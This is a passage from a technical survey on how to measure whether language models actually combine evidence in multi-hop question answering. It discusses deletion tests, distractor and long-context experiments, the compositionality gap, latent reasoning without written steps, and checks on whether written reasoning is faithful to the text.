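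Joren and colleagues found that models still answered some of these questions correctly after the researchers had excluded every question the model could answer closed-book. Frey's FondueQA places each fact in only one document, which rules out leftover copies but not inferences like this one.

Either of two gold passages can also be enough on its own. Jain and Vedam tested Qwen-3 8B on 51 HotpotQA questions, deleting each gold passage separately and then both together. In seven cases (13.7%), neither single deletion changed the answer, but deleting both made the model fail. BNR would be zero for these questions, as if the model did not need the text, even though it needed at least one of the two passages.

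*XHotpotQA* (2026), a benchmark that mixes languages within a question, proposes a test that would separate these cases. The model gets the question with both gold paragraphs, with only the one that identifies the bridge entity, with only the one that contains the answer, and with neither. The gain from the complete chain is then:

gain = score with both − the highest of the other three scores

If a model answers correctly when given either paragraph alone but fails when given neither, the gain is zero, and the text supplied the answer without the model having to combine facts. If it also answers correctly when given neither, memory or luck was enough. All four scores are therefore worth reporting, not only the gain. This design also has no distractors that could supply evidence after a paragraph is removed.

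### Needing evidence and using it

We can't tell from these explanations how the model answered when it had all the evidence. A paragraph that the model could do without may still have affected it, and Lei and Liu provide direct evidence of this. Before a language model writes its answer, it scores every token that could come first. Lei and Liu deleted either a supporting sentence or an equally long non-supporting one, and measured the shift in these scores as 1 minus the correlation between the scores before and after. When neither deletion changed the answer, deleting the supporting sentence still shifted the scores more in 82.7% of cases, where chance would give 50%. This effect need not have been a reasoning step, because a sentence can make some answers seem more plausible without the model combining it with anything.

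A wrong answer after a deletion is ambiguous, because a model that abstains may still know the answer. In one of Jain and Vedam's examples, Qwen-3 8B gave a county's population correctly, then answered "Unknown" after the passage on the county was deleted. BNR counts such a refusal as a sign that the model needed the evidence, whether or not it knew the population. A prompt that encourages models to abstain could therefore raise BNR without changing how they answer the complete questions. Tao and colleagues' prompt for MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA tells the model to answer from the passages and output only the answer, but includes no instruction for when the passages are insufficient.

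Tao and colleagues say BNR measures whether a correct answer survives deletion, not whether the model internally used a hop. A high BNR on well-made items is still much better evidence of in-context composition than accuracy alone, because it rules out answers that needed only some of the evidence. BNR does not show the order in which the model used the facts, or whether the model identified the bridge entity before looking for the answer.

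## Failing to find the evidence versus failing to combine it

Deletion tests apply to right answers. When a model answers wrongly, it may have overlooked a fact, or it may have found every fact but failed to combine them, which is the problem behind Premise 4.

### What the gold-only setting can separate

Asking the same questions with only the gold paragraphs helps to tell these errors apart. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in the gold-only setting and 72 in the distractor setting. The extra paragraphs caused the net loss of 18 correct answers, which is a reasonable estimate of how much having to select evidence lowers the model's score.

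Overlooked sentences don't account for the whole accuracy gap between the distractor and gold-only versions. A model might find all the evidence it needs but wrongly choose Kevin Larsen, the 2014 MVP, over Buddy Hield. Larsen is absent from the gold-only version, so this error counts toward the gap.

The ten errors in the gold-only setting are better evidence of failed combination, because the model had very little to search through. But some come from faulty answer keys or from correct answers worded differently from the key. A model can also have the right paragraph and fail to extract the fact from it. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, looked for this extraction failure in systems that search for their own documents. It made up nearly half of the failures at individual hops, and no change to the search that they tried fixed it.

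Zhang, Meng and Collier's gold-only results in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* show how mixed these errors can be. Qwen2.5-14B scored 41.57% EM on MuSiQue's two-hop questions, 37.65% on three-hop and 48.15% on four-hop. If most of its errors were failures to combine facts, its four-hop score should have been the lowest. Exact matching probably accounts for many of the errors, since Zhang and colleagues estimate that a more lenient comparison would add 8 to 15 points to their MuSiQue scores.

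The gold-only score is not always a ceiling either. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) reports that a system that searches in several rounds can outperform one given the ideal evidence at the start. Searching in rounds may help by breaking the question into parts. The gap would then be negative, even though having to select evidence surely lowers the score somewhat.

### Splitting accuracy into two factors

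The comparison rests on a simple model of how a right answer comes about:

P(correct) = P(all evidence noticed) × P(correct given that it was noticed)

If a model notices all the evidence for 80% of the questions in the distractor setting, and answers 90% of those and none of the others correctly, its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Of its 28 errors per 100 questions, 20 come from missed evidence and 8 from later mistakes. In practice we observe only the model's accuracy in the distractor and gold-only settings. If we assume that it notices all the evidence in the gold-only setting, its accuracy there gives us the 90%, and dividing 72 by 90 gives us the 80%.

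The formula ignores memory and lucky guesses, which let a model answer correctly with evidence missing. Let N be the probability that it notices everything, C the probability that it is correct when it does, and G the probability that it is correct when it doesn't. Then:

P(correct) = N × C + (1 − N) × G

With N = 0.8, C = 0.9 and G = 0.5, accuracy is 0.72 + 0.10 = 82%. Someone using the simpler formula would divide 82 by 90 and conclude that the model notices all the evidence 91% of the time. The true figure is 80%, so they would underestimate how often the model misses evidence by about half.

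A G of 0.5 is not extreme. The three current models in REALHOP answered 65.4% of MuSiQue questions correctly after losing the evidence for one hop. One could put a figure like that into the formula and solve for N:

N = (P(correct) − G) / (C − G)

This works poorly when G is close to C. If C is 0.90 and G is 0.65, a one-point error in the measured accuracy changes N by four points. Deleting a paragraph also only approximates overlooking it, because a model that misses one sentence may still use the rest of the paragraph.

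Memory can raise C as well, so C is not a pure measure of combination.

### Where the gold documents stand

Researchers can also study missed evidence by moving documents within the prompt, which changes how easily a model finds them without changing their content. Zhang and colleagues gave models 18 documents, two gold and 16 distractors, for each of 1,246 two-hop MuSiQue questions. They divided the list into three zones of six documents and put the gold documents in the same zone or in different ones. In a second run, the prompt also identified the two gold documents by number.

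The table gives the results for Ministral-8B. The last column divides the ordinary score by the gold-only score, as in the simple two-factor formula.

| Gold documents | EM | EM with the documents named | Implied share with all evidence noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the first zone | 29.71 | 31.44 | 79% |
| Both in the middle zone | 18.67 | 26.50 | 50% |
| Both in the last zone | 14.96 | 22.87 | 40% |
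| One in the first, one in the middle | 21.54 | 27.61 | 58% |
| No distractors | 37.40 | – | 100%, by assumption |

Moving both documents from the first zone to the last halved the score even though the text was the same, so failure to combine the evidence is a poor explanation for the drop.

Zhang and colleagues' main finding, which they call the "Weakest Link Effect", is that the worse-placed document determines the accuracy. The table supports this only in part. The split placement scored 21.54, about halfway between the middle zone's score (2.87 points lower) and the average of the two zones (2.65 points higher). If the model noticed each document independently, we would expect about 23.5. The evidence from a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, is stronger. That model scored 38.22 with both documents in the first zone, 32.00 with both in the middle, and 30.50 with one in each.

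The comparison is also flawed because it doesn't hold position within a zone constant. When both gold documents share a zone, one of them is always first in that zone, and in the first zone that makes it first in the whole list. Scores for the split placements are averaged over several positions. On one set of 2WikiMultihopQA questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.56 with both documents in the first zone and 24.83 with both in the middle. With one document in each of these zones, it scored 33.67 when each was first in its zone and 24.58 when each was last. The document in the first zone seems to have made up for the one in the middle only when both came first in their zones. Zhang and colleagues report that position within a zone made little difference on MuSiQue, so the flaw may matter less for Ministral's scores.

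They also found that the distance between the gold documents hardly mattered. Varying it within a zone usually changed MuSiQue scores by no more than about 3 points. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) seems to report the opposite: accuracy on multilingual two-hop questions fell as more distractors separated the two documents, especially distractors on a related topic. But that experiment inserted new documents, so the context grew as the distance did. Zhang and colleagues kept the same 18 documents and only rearranged them, which isolates distance better. (The order of the two gold documents relative to each other is a separate matter, and bears more on the intermediate steps.)

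### Why naming the documents also shrinks the search

Naming the gold documents raised accuracy in the last zone by 4.83 to 11.49 points, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models could combine the facts but had failed to find them.

The instruction draws attention to two documents, but it also reduces the 153 possible pairs in a list of 18 to one. It would therefore also help a model that had processed every document but couldn't select between rival candidates, because it in effect rules out the rivals. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues describe the gain as an upper bound on the effect of failing to notice evidence.

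It may not be a firm upper bound, because a model can make poor use of the instruction. With both documents in the last zone, Ministral scored only 22.87 when the prompt named them, compared with 37.40 when the other 16 documents were absent. Naming the documents closed about a third of the gap. The rest could come from evidence the model still failed to notice, or from distractors that interfered as it combined the facts.

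Qwen3-8B did better when it could reason at length before answering. According to the main text of the paper, it matched or exceeded its gold-only score despite the distractors. This seems to hold for NeoQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about invented news events, where its gold-only accuracy was 71.64%. But according to the appendix, distractors still lowered its score on MuSiQue. Naming the gold documents raised its MuSiQue score by 2.57 to 5.26 points, depending on the zone, which suggests that the model had not already found all the evidence. On NeoQA, reasoning made its output about six times as long.

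All of these models are small, and none is current. The three current models in REALHOP averaged 87.4% on MuSiQue when given all the paragraphs, so the position of the evidence can't be lowering their scores nearly as much as it lowered Ministral's. Longer contexts are a better place to look for failures to find evidence.

### A few hard distractors in a long context

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with three kinds of text. Hard distractors were Wikipedia passages that a BM25 search returned for the question, and GPT-4o-mini then removed any that contained the answer. Random distractors were arbitrary Wikipedia passages. The easy filler repeated a few short sentences, beginning with "The grass is green".

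The table shows how the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 HotpotQA questions changes with the share of hard distractors when the length is fixed at 128,000 tokens. GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

| Share of hard distractors | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest is easy filler | 70.0 | 60.0 | 51.0 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 44.0 | 48.0 |
| Rest is random passages | 49.0 | 51.0 | 45.0 | 43.5 | 38.0 | 45.0 | 48.0 |

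In the first row, the whole decline happens by the 10% mark. At 100 to 150 tokens per passage, 1% is only about ten passages, roughly as many distractors as an ordinary HotpotQA item has, and they lower the score by ten points.

Gao and colleagues measure how early the damage comes with a drop ratio:

drop ratio = (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 10%) / (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 100%)

A steady decline would give 0.1. Here the ratio is 22.5/22.0, or about 1.02.

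They explain the curve through attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the tokens in its context. The weights add up to 1, so distractors compete with the gold passage for them. If p is the share of hard distractors, the weight on the gold passage is approximately:

α(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

Here *a* is the competition from a context with only weaker distractors, *b* is the competition from a context with only hard distractors, and *c* is the competition from the rest of the prompt. In the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that do most of the retrieving, a hard-distractor token received on average about 340 times the weight of an easy one. Even if only 10% of distractor tokens are hard, they then account for 34 of every 34.9 units of competition from distractors, or 97%.

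This explains why the first hard distractors lower accuracy so much, but it doesn't fully explain why adding more has so little effect. By the same formula, raising the share of hard distractors from 10% to 100% cuts the weight on the gold passage by nearly another factor of ten, yet accuracy on HotpotQA stayed about the same. Memory and guessing may have kept the score from falling further, or the model may have needed very little attention on the passage.

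The second row shows hardly any first-drop effect, because random passages alone had already lowered the score to 49.0. With 200 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so most of the variation in that row could be chance. For HotpotQA at this length, the large drop seems to come from replacing repeated sentences with real passages, whether or not those passages resemble the question.

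Comparing contexts of different lengths helps to separate hardness from length:

| Distractors | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy filler only | 86.5 | 80.0 | 70.0 |
| Random passages only | 80.0 | 60.5 | 49.0 |
| Hard distractors only | 67.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 |

Length alone lowered scores by 16.5 points, even when the filler was clearly not evidence. At 4,000 tokens, random passages lowered scores much less than hard distractors did, but by 32,000 tokens the difference had almost disappeared. Designers can therefore make a test difficult by adding either a few carefully chosen distractors or a large number of random ones.

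Gao and colleagues saw something similar when they removed distractors. Cutting the context from 131,000 tokens to 47,000 helped about equally whether they removed hard or random passages. Removing hard passages helped more only at 27,000 tokens, when almost no hard ones remained.

The number of documents matters separately from length and hardness. *More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) used questions from a multi-hop dataset and held the total length and the position of the relevant information constant. Models still did worse with more documents.

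These variables often change with the number of hops. In CRiT-QA, by Yun and colleagues, the four-hop questions also have the most competing chains, so the lower scores on those questions could reflect longer reasoning, more misleading text or both.

### Long-context suites built from the same questions

Several long-document benchmarks reuse these datasets with longer contexts. *LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) took 200 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue and replaced the paragraphs with the full Wikipedia passages they came from. It put in the supporting passages first, added distracting ones up to a maximum length, and then shuffled them all. The HotpotQA contexts average 9,151 words, about ten times the original length.

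Longer passages can also make a question easier. Hield's full article might well mention the award, and then one document would be enough.

LongBench also shows that a low score can reflect neither kind of failure. Llama2-7B-chat scored 25.4 F1 on HotpotQA with the documents and 25.5 without them. It could take in only about 4,000 tokens, so Bai and colleagues cut the middle out of longer prompts, which probably removed much of the evidence.

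*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) inserts the gold paragraphs among others drawn at random from the same dataset, adding as many as the chosen length requires. As the context grew, Yi-34B's question-answering score fell toward its score with no documents, and some of its wrong answers matched those it gave without any text. Near that score, the test was measuring little more than what the model remembered from training.

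*HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) presents a leaderboard that compares models on five tasks, including RULER's HotpotQA task, at up to 128,000 tokens. One HotpotQA question asks for the address of the pub whose landlord is Mick Carter, a character in the BBC soap opera *EastEnders*. The question comes with a list of at least 1,390 documents. Document 170 is about Carter, and document 252 is about his pub, the Queen Victoria. Other documents cover an album by the Weeknd and an American brewer.

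The leaderboard also includes the same kind of task with single-hop questions from SQuAD. The table gives the percentage correct on 100 questions per task. The last column is the square of the SQuAD score.

| Model | SQuAD | HotpotQA | SQuAD squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88 | 70 | 77 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82 | 64 | 67 |
| Palmyra X5 | 78 | 57 | 61 |
| Amazon Nova Premier | 71 | 57 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85 | 55 | 72 |
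| Llama 4 Maverick | 78 | 55 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 77 | 53 | 59 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 68 | 47 | 46 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 56 | 41 | 31 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 59 | 37 | 35 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 59 | 35 | 35 |
| Mean | 73 | 52 | 54 |

Every model did worse on HotpotQA than on SQuAD. A two-hop question gives a model two chances to miss something, which could explain most of the drop. If each hop were as hard as a SQuAD question, and success on one were independent of success on the other, the HotpotQA score would be about the square of the SQuAD score. The squares average 54 and the actual scores average 52, so under these assumptions a separate failure to combine facts explains little of the drop.

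That calculation is rough because each score has a margin of error of up to 10 points and yes-or-no guesses raise scores more on HotpotQA. The scoring also counts a response as correct only if it contains the whole reference answer. For the Mick Carter question, the reference is "46 Albert Square, Walford, London E20", so a model that answered only "Walford" would be marked wrong. When Gao and colleagues checked 200 HotpotQA responses in their own experiments, this kind of matching had rejected 36 correct ones. If it rejected correct answers at a similar rate here, GPT-4.1's true accuracy could be well above 70%.

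The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the table doesn't show what the best systems can do now. It is more useful for understanding the task, which mostly tests whether a model can find two particular paragraphs among more than a thousand. Min and colleagues' test with 500 distractors showed that extra length doesn't force a model to use both paragraphs.

If accuracy drops when the same questions are given longer contexts, the drop is easier to interpret than any single score, because the two facts and the step that combines them haven't changed. Mai and Attia report results at only one context length per task, and they don't report scores with only the gold paragraphs or with no documents.

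## Checking the intermediate steps, with and without written reasoning

A model that answers "Sacramento Kings" may not have first identified the bridge entity, Buddy Hield. To check, we can ask about each hop separately or have the model write out its reasoning. Both methods make the bridge entity visible, but neither directly shows what the model does when it has to answer the whole question immediately.

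### Asking about each hop separately

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer ... Sub-Questions?*, split each of 1,000 HotpotQA bridge questions into two sub-questions. They then tested three systems on the original questions and the sub-questions in the distractor setting.

In one example, the question asks when Guns N' Roses did a promo for a movie in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York police detective. The model correctly answers "1999", but when asked which movie this was, it names *True Lies*, which comes from a distractor, instead of *End of Days*.

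A system can answer each of the three questions correctly or incorrectly, which gives eight possible patterns. The table shows how often each pattern occurred for DecompRC, the most accurate of the three systems, with answers scored by exact match.

| Full question | First hop | Second hop | Share | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 31.3% | Combination, though a shortcut is still possible |
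| Right | Right | Wrong | 7.2% | The full question contained a clue that the second sub-question lacks |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19.1% | A shortcut that skips the first hop |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 5.5% | A shortcut or luck |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 3.0% | Failure to combine the facts |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 18.6% | Failure on the second hop |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3.4% | Failure on the first hop |
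| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.9% | Failure on both hops |

DecompRC missed at least one sub-question for half of the full questions it answered correctly. Across the three systems, this share ranged from 49.8% to 60.4%. Some of these failures are only differences in wording, and a more lenient comparison lowers the range to 38–49%.

A missed sub-question is only limited evidence that a model used a shortcut, because systems trained on long questions may handle short ones badly. DecompRC scored 7 F1 points lower on the second sub-questions than on the full questions, even though the answers are the same and the second sub-questions name the bridge entity.

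Correct sub-answers have the opposite weakness, because a model that can perform both hops may still skip one when answering the full question. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering*, gave a model four passages per question, two of which contained the sub-answers. On questions that form a chain, it correctly answered 76.2% of the first hops, 61.2% of the second hops and 60.5% of the full questions. If the full question required both hops and success on them were independent, the expected score would be about 47%. Success on the two hops may well be correlated, but the full-question score is close to the 61.2% we would expect if the first hop never mattered.

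Results also depend on how many questions a model has to get right. *MoreHopQA* (Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues, 2024) extends two-hop questions with a further step, such as finding the date three weeks after someone's birth. The paper reports that GPT-4 answered all the corresponding sub-questions correctly in 38.7% of cases. A model that gets each of six questions right 85% of the time, with independent errors, would get all six right about 38% of the time. A low rate of fully correct chains may therefore reflect ordinary mistakes rather than shortcuts.

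### The compositionality gap

The fifth row of the table is the clearest sign that a model failed to combine facts. In 2022, Press and colleagues named this kind of failure the compositionality gap, after finding it in the GPT-3 family of models. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines it as the proportion of examples for which a model gets both hops right but the composition wrong:

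gap = (both hops right, full question wrong) / (all questions)

By this definition, a model that recalls very few facts has a small gap, because it rarely gets both hops right. Dividing only by the number of questions for which both hops are right avoids this problem. For DecompRC, the first definition gives 3.0% and the second gives 3.0/(31.3 + 3.0), or 8.7%.

Press and colleagues asked their questions without any paragraphs, so their closed-book gap measures how often a model fails to combine two facts it remembers. We can apply the same formula to questions with paragraphs, as with DecompRC, but a large closed-book gap does not imply a large gap in the distractor setting.

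Studies of models' internal processing suggest one reason for the closed-book gap. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that these studies found that a model often retrieves the bridge entity correctly, but its later layers then fail to use it.

### What writing down the bridge entity changes

A language model computes each token of its answer by passing information through a fixed series of layers. Without written steps, it has to identify Hield in some layer and find his team in a later one. Once it has written his name, it can start looking up his team from the first layer.

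A high score shows that the network can combine facts internally if the model answered without written reasoning and we have ruled out memory and shortcuts. If the model wrote out its reasoning, a high score shows at most that it can perform single lookups one after another.

Models usually score higher when they write out their reasoning. Huang and colleagues found that doing so raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 36.4% to 44.6% on MuSiQue and Qwen2.5-7B's from 28.6% to 36.2%, though Qwen2.5-14B gained only 2 points. These gains don't separately measure how well a model combines facts, because writing out the reasoning may also help it find the evidence.

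Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, isolated two-hop reasoning better by teaching four models facts about invented people. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models could recall each fact, and could usually work out where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote down the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance.

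Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model's internal representation of the bridge entity as an output may not work as an input. While learning the first fact, the model learns to produce "Hay" as an output, but it needs "Hay" as an input to look up the birthplace. Writing the name down solves this problem. They tried to solve it inside Llama 3 8B by storing the first-hop facts in earlier layers and, separately, by training the model to represent the bridge entity internally, but neither method helped.

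The models' failure was specific to facts they had learned separately in this training. When the first fact was new but the second was a real-world fact Llama had already learned, it answered about 20% of two-hop questions without written steps. A later method, from *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), raised a Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on this kind of question from 11% to 41% by changing how the new facts are written into the model.

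In the condition most relevant to the distractor setting, Balesni and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a prompt containing the two facts it needed, shuffled among the facts for ten other couples. The model answered some questions correctly without written steps or extra training. Guessing among the eleven birthplaces would succeed about 9% of the time. The model doesn't have to retrieve either fact from its weights, so results about facts learned in training may badly underestimate what it can do when the paragraphs are in the prompt.

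### How a small network connects two facts

In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B short chains of facts with invented names. For example, they told the model which genus a species belongs to and which family that genus belongs to, then asked for the species' family.

The model could identify the right family when the prompt contained a single chain. Adding a second chain about another species halved the probability it assigned to the right family. With more chains, it assigned the right family about the same probability as each wrong one. Evidently it could identify the families at the ends of the chains, but not which chain to follow.

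To see how such guessing could arise, Guo and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with only three layers. Each of its prompts contained five chains of meaningless symbols. In place of these symbols, suppose the prompt has two chains:

2015 → Hield, Hield → Kings

2014 → Larsen, Larsen → Otters

The prompt ends with "2015", and the right answer is "Kings". The fully trained network finds it in three steps:

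1. In the first layer, each item to the right of an arrow copies the item to its left. "Hield" now carries the label "2015", and "Kings" carries the label "Hield".
2. In the second layer, the final "2015" attends to the item with the matching label, which is "Hield", and copies it.
3. In the third layer, the final position uses "Hield" to find the item with that label, which is "Kings", and outputs it.

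Guo and colleagues call this the sequential query mechanism. It performs one hop per layer after the first, so k hops need k + 1 layers.

Earlier in training, the network used a simpler method. The final position attended equally to everything on the right of an arrow: Hield, Kings, Larsen and Otters. Hield and Larsen also appear on the left of an arrow, and the network had learned to count those appearances negatively, which canceled them out. That left the two teams with equal scores, so the choice between them was effectively random. The network stopped using this method quite suddenly, after about 800 training steps, and then reached 100% accuracy.

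Llama-2-7B seems to have been at the guessing stage before Guo and colleagues trained it further on 1,000 prompts, each with one relevant chain and one distracting chain. After this training, it usually answered correctly even with five chains in the prompt. This fits their prediction that it would switch to the sequential method, which works for any number of chains. But other methods could generalize this way too, and a model with many more than three layers could implement them.

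The result shows that a poor score without written reasoning need not reflect a fixed limit. Llama-2-7B already had enough layers to combine two facts, and it began doing so reliably after a little training.

A model may also use a shortcut and a two-hop route at the same time. Balesni and colleagues cite an analysis by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) that found both in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In such a model, an answer may not come from composition or a shortcut alone.

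### Why paragraph order can matter

In most current language models, a causal mask prevents each token from using information from later tokens. The model can therefore connect Hield to the award while processing the paragraph about him only if the tournament paragraph comes first. Otherwise, it has to make the connection later.

The sequential query mechanism makes its connections at the end of the prompt, where both paragraphs are visible, so in principle it should work with the paragraphs in either order. A model that is sensitive to their order probably makes some connections earlier.

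Huang and colleagues tested this on MuSiQue by putting the gold paragraphs in hop order and then in reverse, with the distractors still present. The table shows the difference between the two orders, averaged over their eight left-to-right models.

| How the models answered | Advantage of hop order over reverse order (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Directly | 0.3 |
| With chain of thought | 0.7 |
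| After training on MuSiQue | 4.3 |
| After the same training, without the causal mask over the prompt | 1.6 |

Without additional training, the order of the hops made little difference on average, and some models did better with the order reversed. After training, all eight models did better with the hops in order, although the paragraphs in the training questions were in no particular order. Removing the mask reduced this advantage by more than half, which is good evidence that left-to-right processing caused much of it.

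Reading the prompt left to right was probably not the only reason models did better with the hops in order. Flan-T5, an older family of models that reads the prompt in both directions, also did about 4 points better with the hops in order in four of its five sizes. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be due to its training data.

All these models are small, and the differences are too slight to explain much of a benchmark score. But a benchmark that always put the gold paragraphs in hop order could slightly favor some models, so shuffling the paragraphs makes sense.

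### How far current models get without written steps

More recent models are far better than Llama-2-7B at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) first tested them on facts from memory, with questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

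Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini's reasoning and instead counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. Some reasoning may have gone unreported and raised the scores, although Greenblatt considers a large effect unlikely. The prompt also included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which gives a model more positions at which to compute before it answers. Without this irrelevant text, Gemini's scores were 46% and 18%. Conditions described as "without written reasoning" can therefore produce quite different scores.

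Greenblatt also gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables of all the facts it might need. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of four-hop questions. Repetition may help because a model reading the second copy can use everything in the first, which gets around the causal mask. However, this task only requires matching identical strings, which is easier than reading paragraphs.

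Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, came closer to the distractor setting. They took chains of real facts from Wikidata, gave every entity an invented name, and mixed each chain with 16 others that used the same relations. With reasoning switched off, the three open models in their main comparison (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) correctly answered 100% of two-hop questions and at least 94% of three-hop questions. Guessing among the final entities of the 17 chains would give about 6%.

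Accuracy fell quickly as chains got longer. Kimi correctly answered 99% of three-hop questions, 81% of four-hop, 58% of five-hop and 29% of six-hop, while the other two models fell to chance by five or six hops. From memory alone, the three models correctly answered only 37% to 64% of two-hop questions, even though Detkov and colleagues had checked that the models knew every fact.

When the facts were in the prompt, the models scored much higher with real names than with invented ones. On six-hop chains, they scored 36% to 71% with real names, 4% to 29% with invented names, and 2% to 6% from memory alone. The models may have used memory for some hops and the prompt for others. Real names might also be easier to process, or a model might guess the end of a chain from what it knows about the start. A score on real-world questions can therefore greatly overstate how many hops a model can perform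 silently using only the text.

Another test in the same paper seems to contradict these results. Given a list of connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points, the three models could nearly always name a direct neighbor of a given point, but could name a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. This task has a difficulty that HotpotQA lacks, because each point has about three neighbors and the model has to exclude points that can be reached in two steps but are also direct neighbors. In the Wikidata chains, each hop leads to a single entity.

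HotpotQA questions need two hops and MuSiQue questions at most four, so combining two clearly stated facts without written reasoning is probably no longer the main obstacle for the best models on these benchmarks. But Detkov and colleagues' prompts state the facts directly, and a model may do worse when it first has to extract them from ordinary paragraphs.

### Whether a correct chain shows that the model used the text

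Suppose a model writes that Hield was the MVP and that he plays for the Kings, and then answers "Sacramento Kings". Each step is correct and agrees with a paragraph, but the model could have produced both facts from its training data, or produced the answer that way and written a plausible explanation for it.

Most checks on written reasoning can't rule this out, because they test only whether the steps agree with the text. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for individual reasoning steps, counts a step as faithful if the context supports or logically implies each of its claims, so a remembered fact passes whenever the context also states it. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, acknowledge this limit and treat the written steps as an output to grade, separate from the model's hidden reasoning.

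Their results also show that a model can cite the right source and still get the step wrong. When they gave models MuSiQue's sub-questions, GPT-5 scored 0.85 F1 for naming the right paragraphs but 0.47 for the sub-answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.88 and 0.70. Differences in wording probably account for some of the gap.

Requiring quotations is stricter. In *SupportChain* (2026), a system must copy a sentence from a passage for every hop, and for 95% to 99% of hops, the quoted sentence occurs in the cited passage. A matching quotation shows that the model located the text, but not that it based its answer on it. The system also inserts each sub-answer into the next sub-question, so its later searches depend on the earlier steps. However, the model that gives the final answer also sees the passages and could ignore those steps.

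Researchers can test whether written steps affect the answer by removing them. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models this way. Removing a step changed the answer less than 18% of the time in most general-purpose models, but in OpenAI's o4-mini it did so 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks. These tasks include judging the sentiment of short texts and solving school math problems, so the percentages may not carry over to multi-hop questions.

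The removal test can also miss steps that mattered. If we delete "The MVP was Buddy Hield" but keep "Hield plays for the Sacramento Kings", the answer will rarely change, because the second sentence contains it. But the model may have needed the first sentence to write the second.

Better evidence comes from removing part of the source text before the model writes anything. Huang and colleagues deleted the first-hop paragraph from MuSiQue questions and separately checked whether Qwen2.5-7B could answer the first hop from memory. The table gives the model's accuracy on two-hop questions.

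| First-hop fact | How the model answered | All paragraphs | First-hop paragraph deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in memory | Directly | 26.0 | 20.8 |
| Not in memory | With chain of thought | 40.3 | 14.8 |
| In memory | Directly | 33.6 | 33.3 |
| In memory | With chain of thought | 40.2 | 30.0 |

When the model could not recall the first fact, deleting the paragraph reduced its accuracy by about a fifth if it answered directly, but by nearly two thirds if it wrote out its reasoning. This suggests that it often took a shortcut when answering directly, and that its written reasoning depended much more on the text. Some of the larger drop may come from the model detecting the missing information as it wrote and declining to answer.

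When the model could recall the first fact, it kept three quarters of its accuracy with written reasoning, probably because it often filled in the missing step from memory. A reader who saw only those reasoning chains might not notice that the paragraphs lacked one of the facts.

When the names are invented, a written step such as "Marlow Tennick was the MVP" must come from the prompt. But the model might still have chosen the Danbridge Otters by matching entity types and mentioned Tennick only to explain the answer.

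One could test for this by changing the written step. Suppose the context also gives another player's team. An examiner replaces "Marlow Tennick" with that player's name in the model's reasoning, deletes everything after the name, and lets the model continue. If the model gives the other player's team, the written name determined its answer. If it still answers "Danbridge Otters", the written name may have had no effect, or the model may have used the tournament paragraph to correct the mistake.
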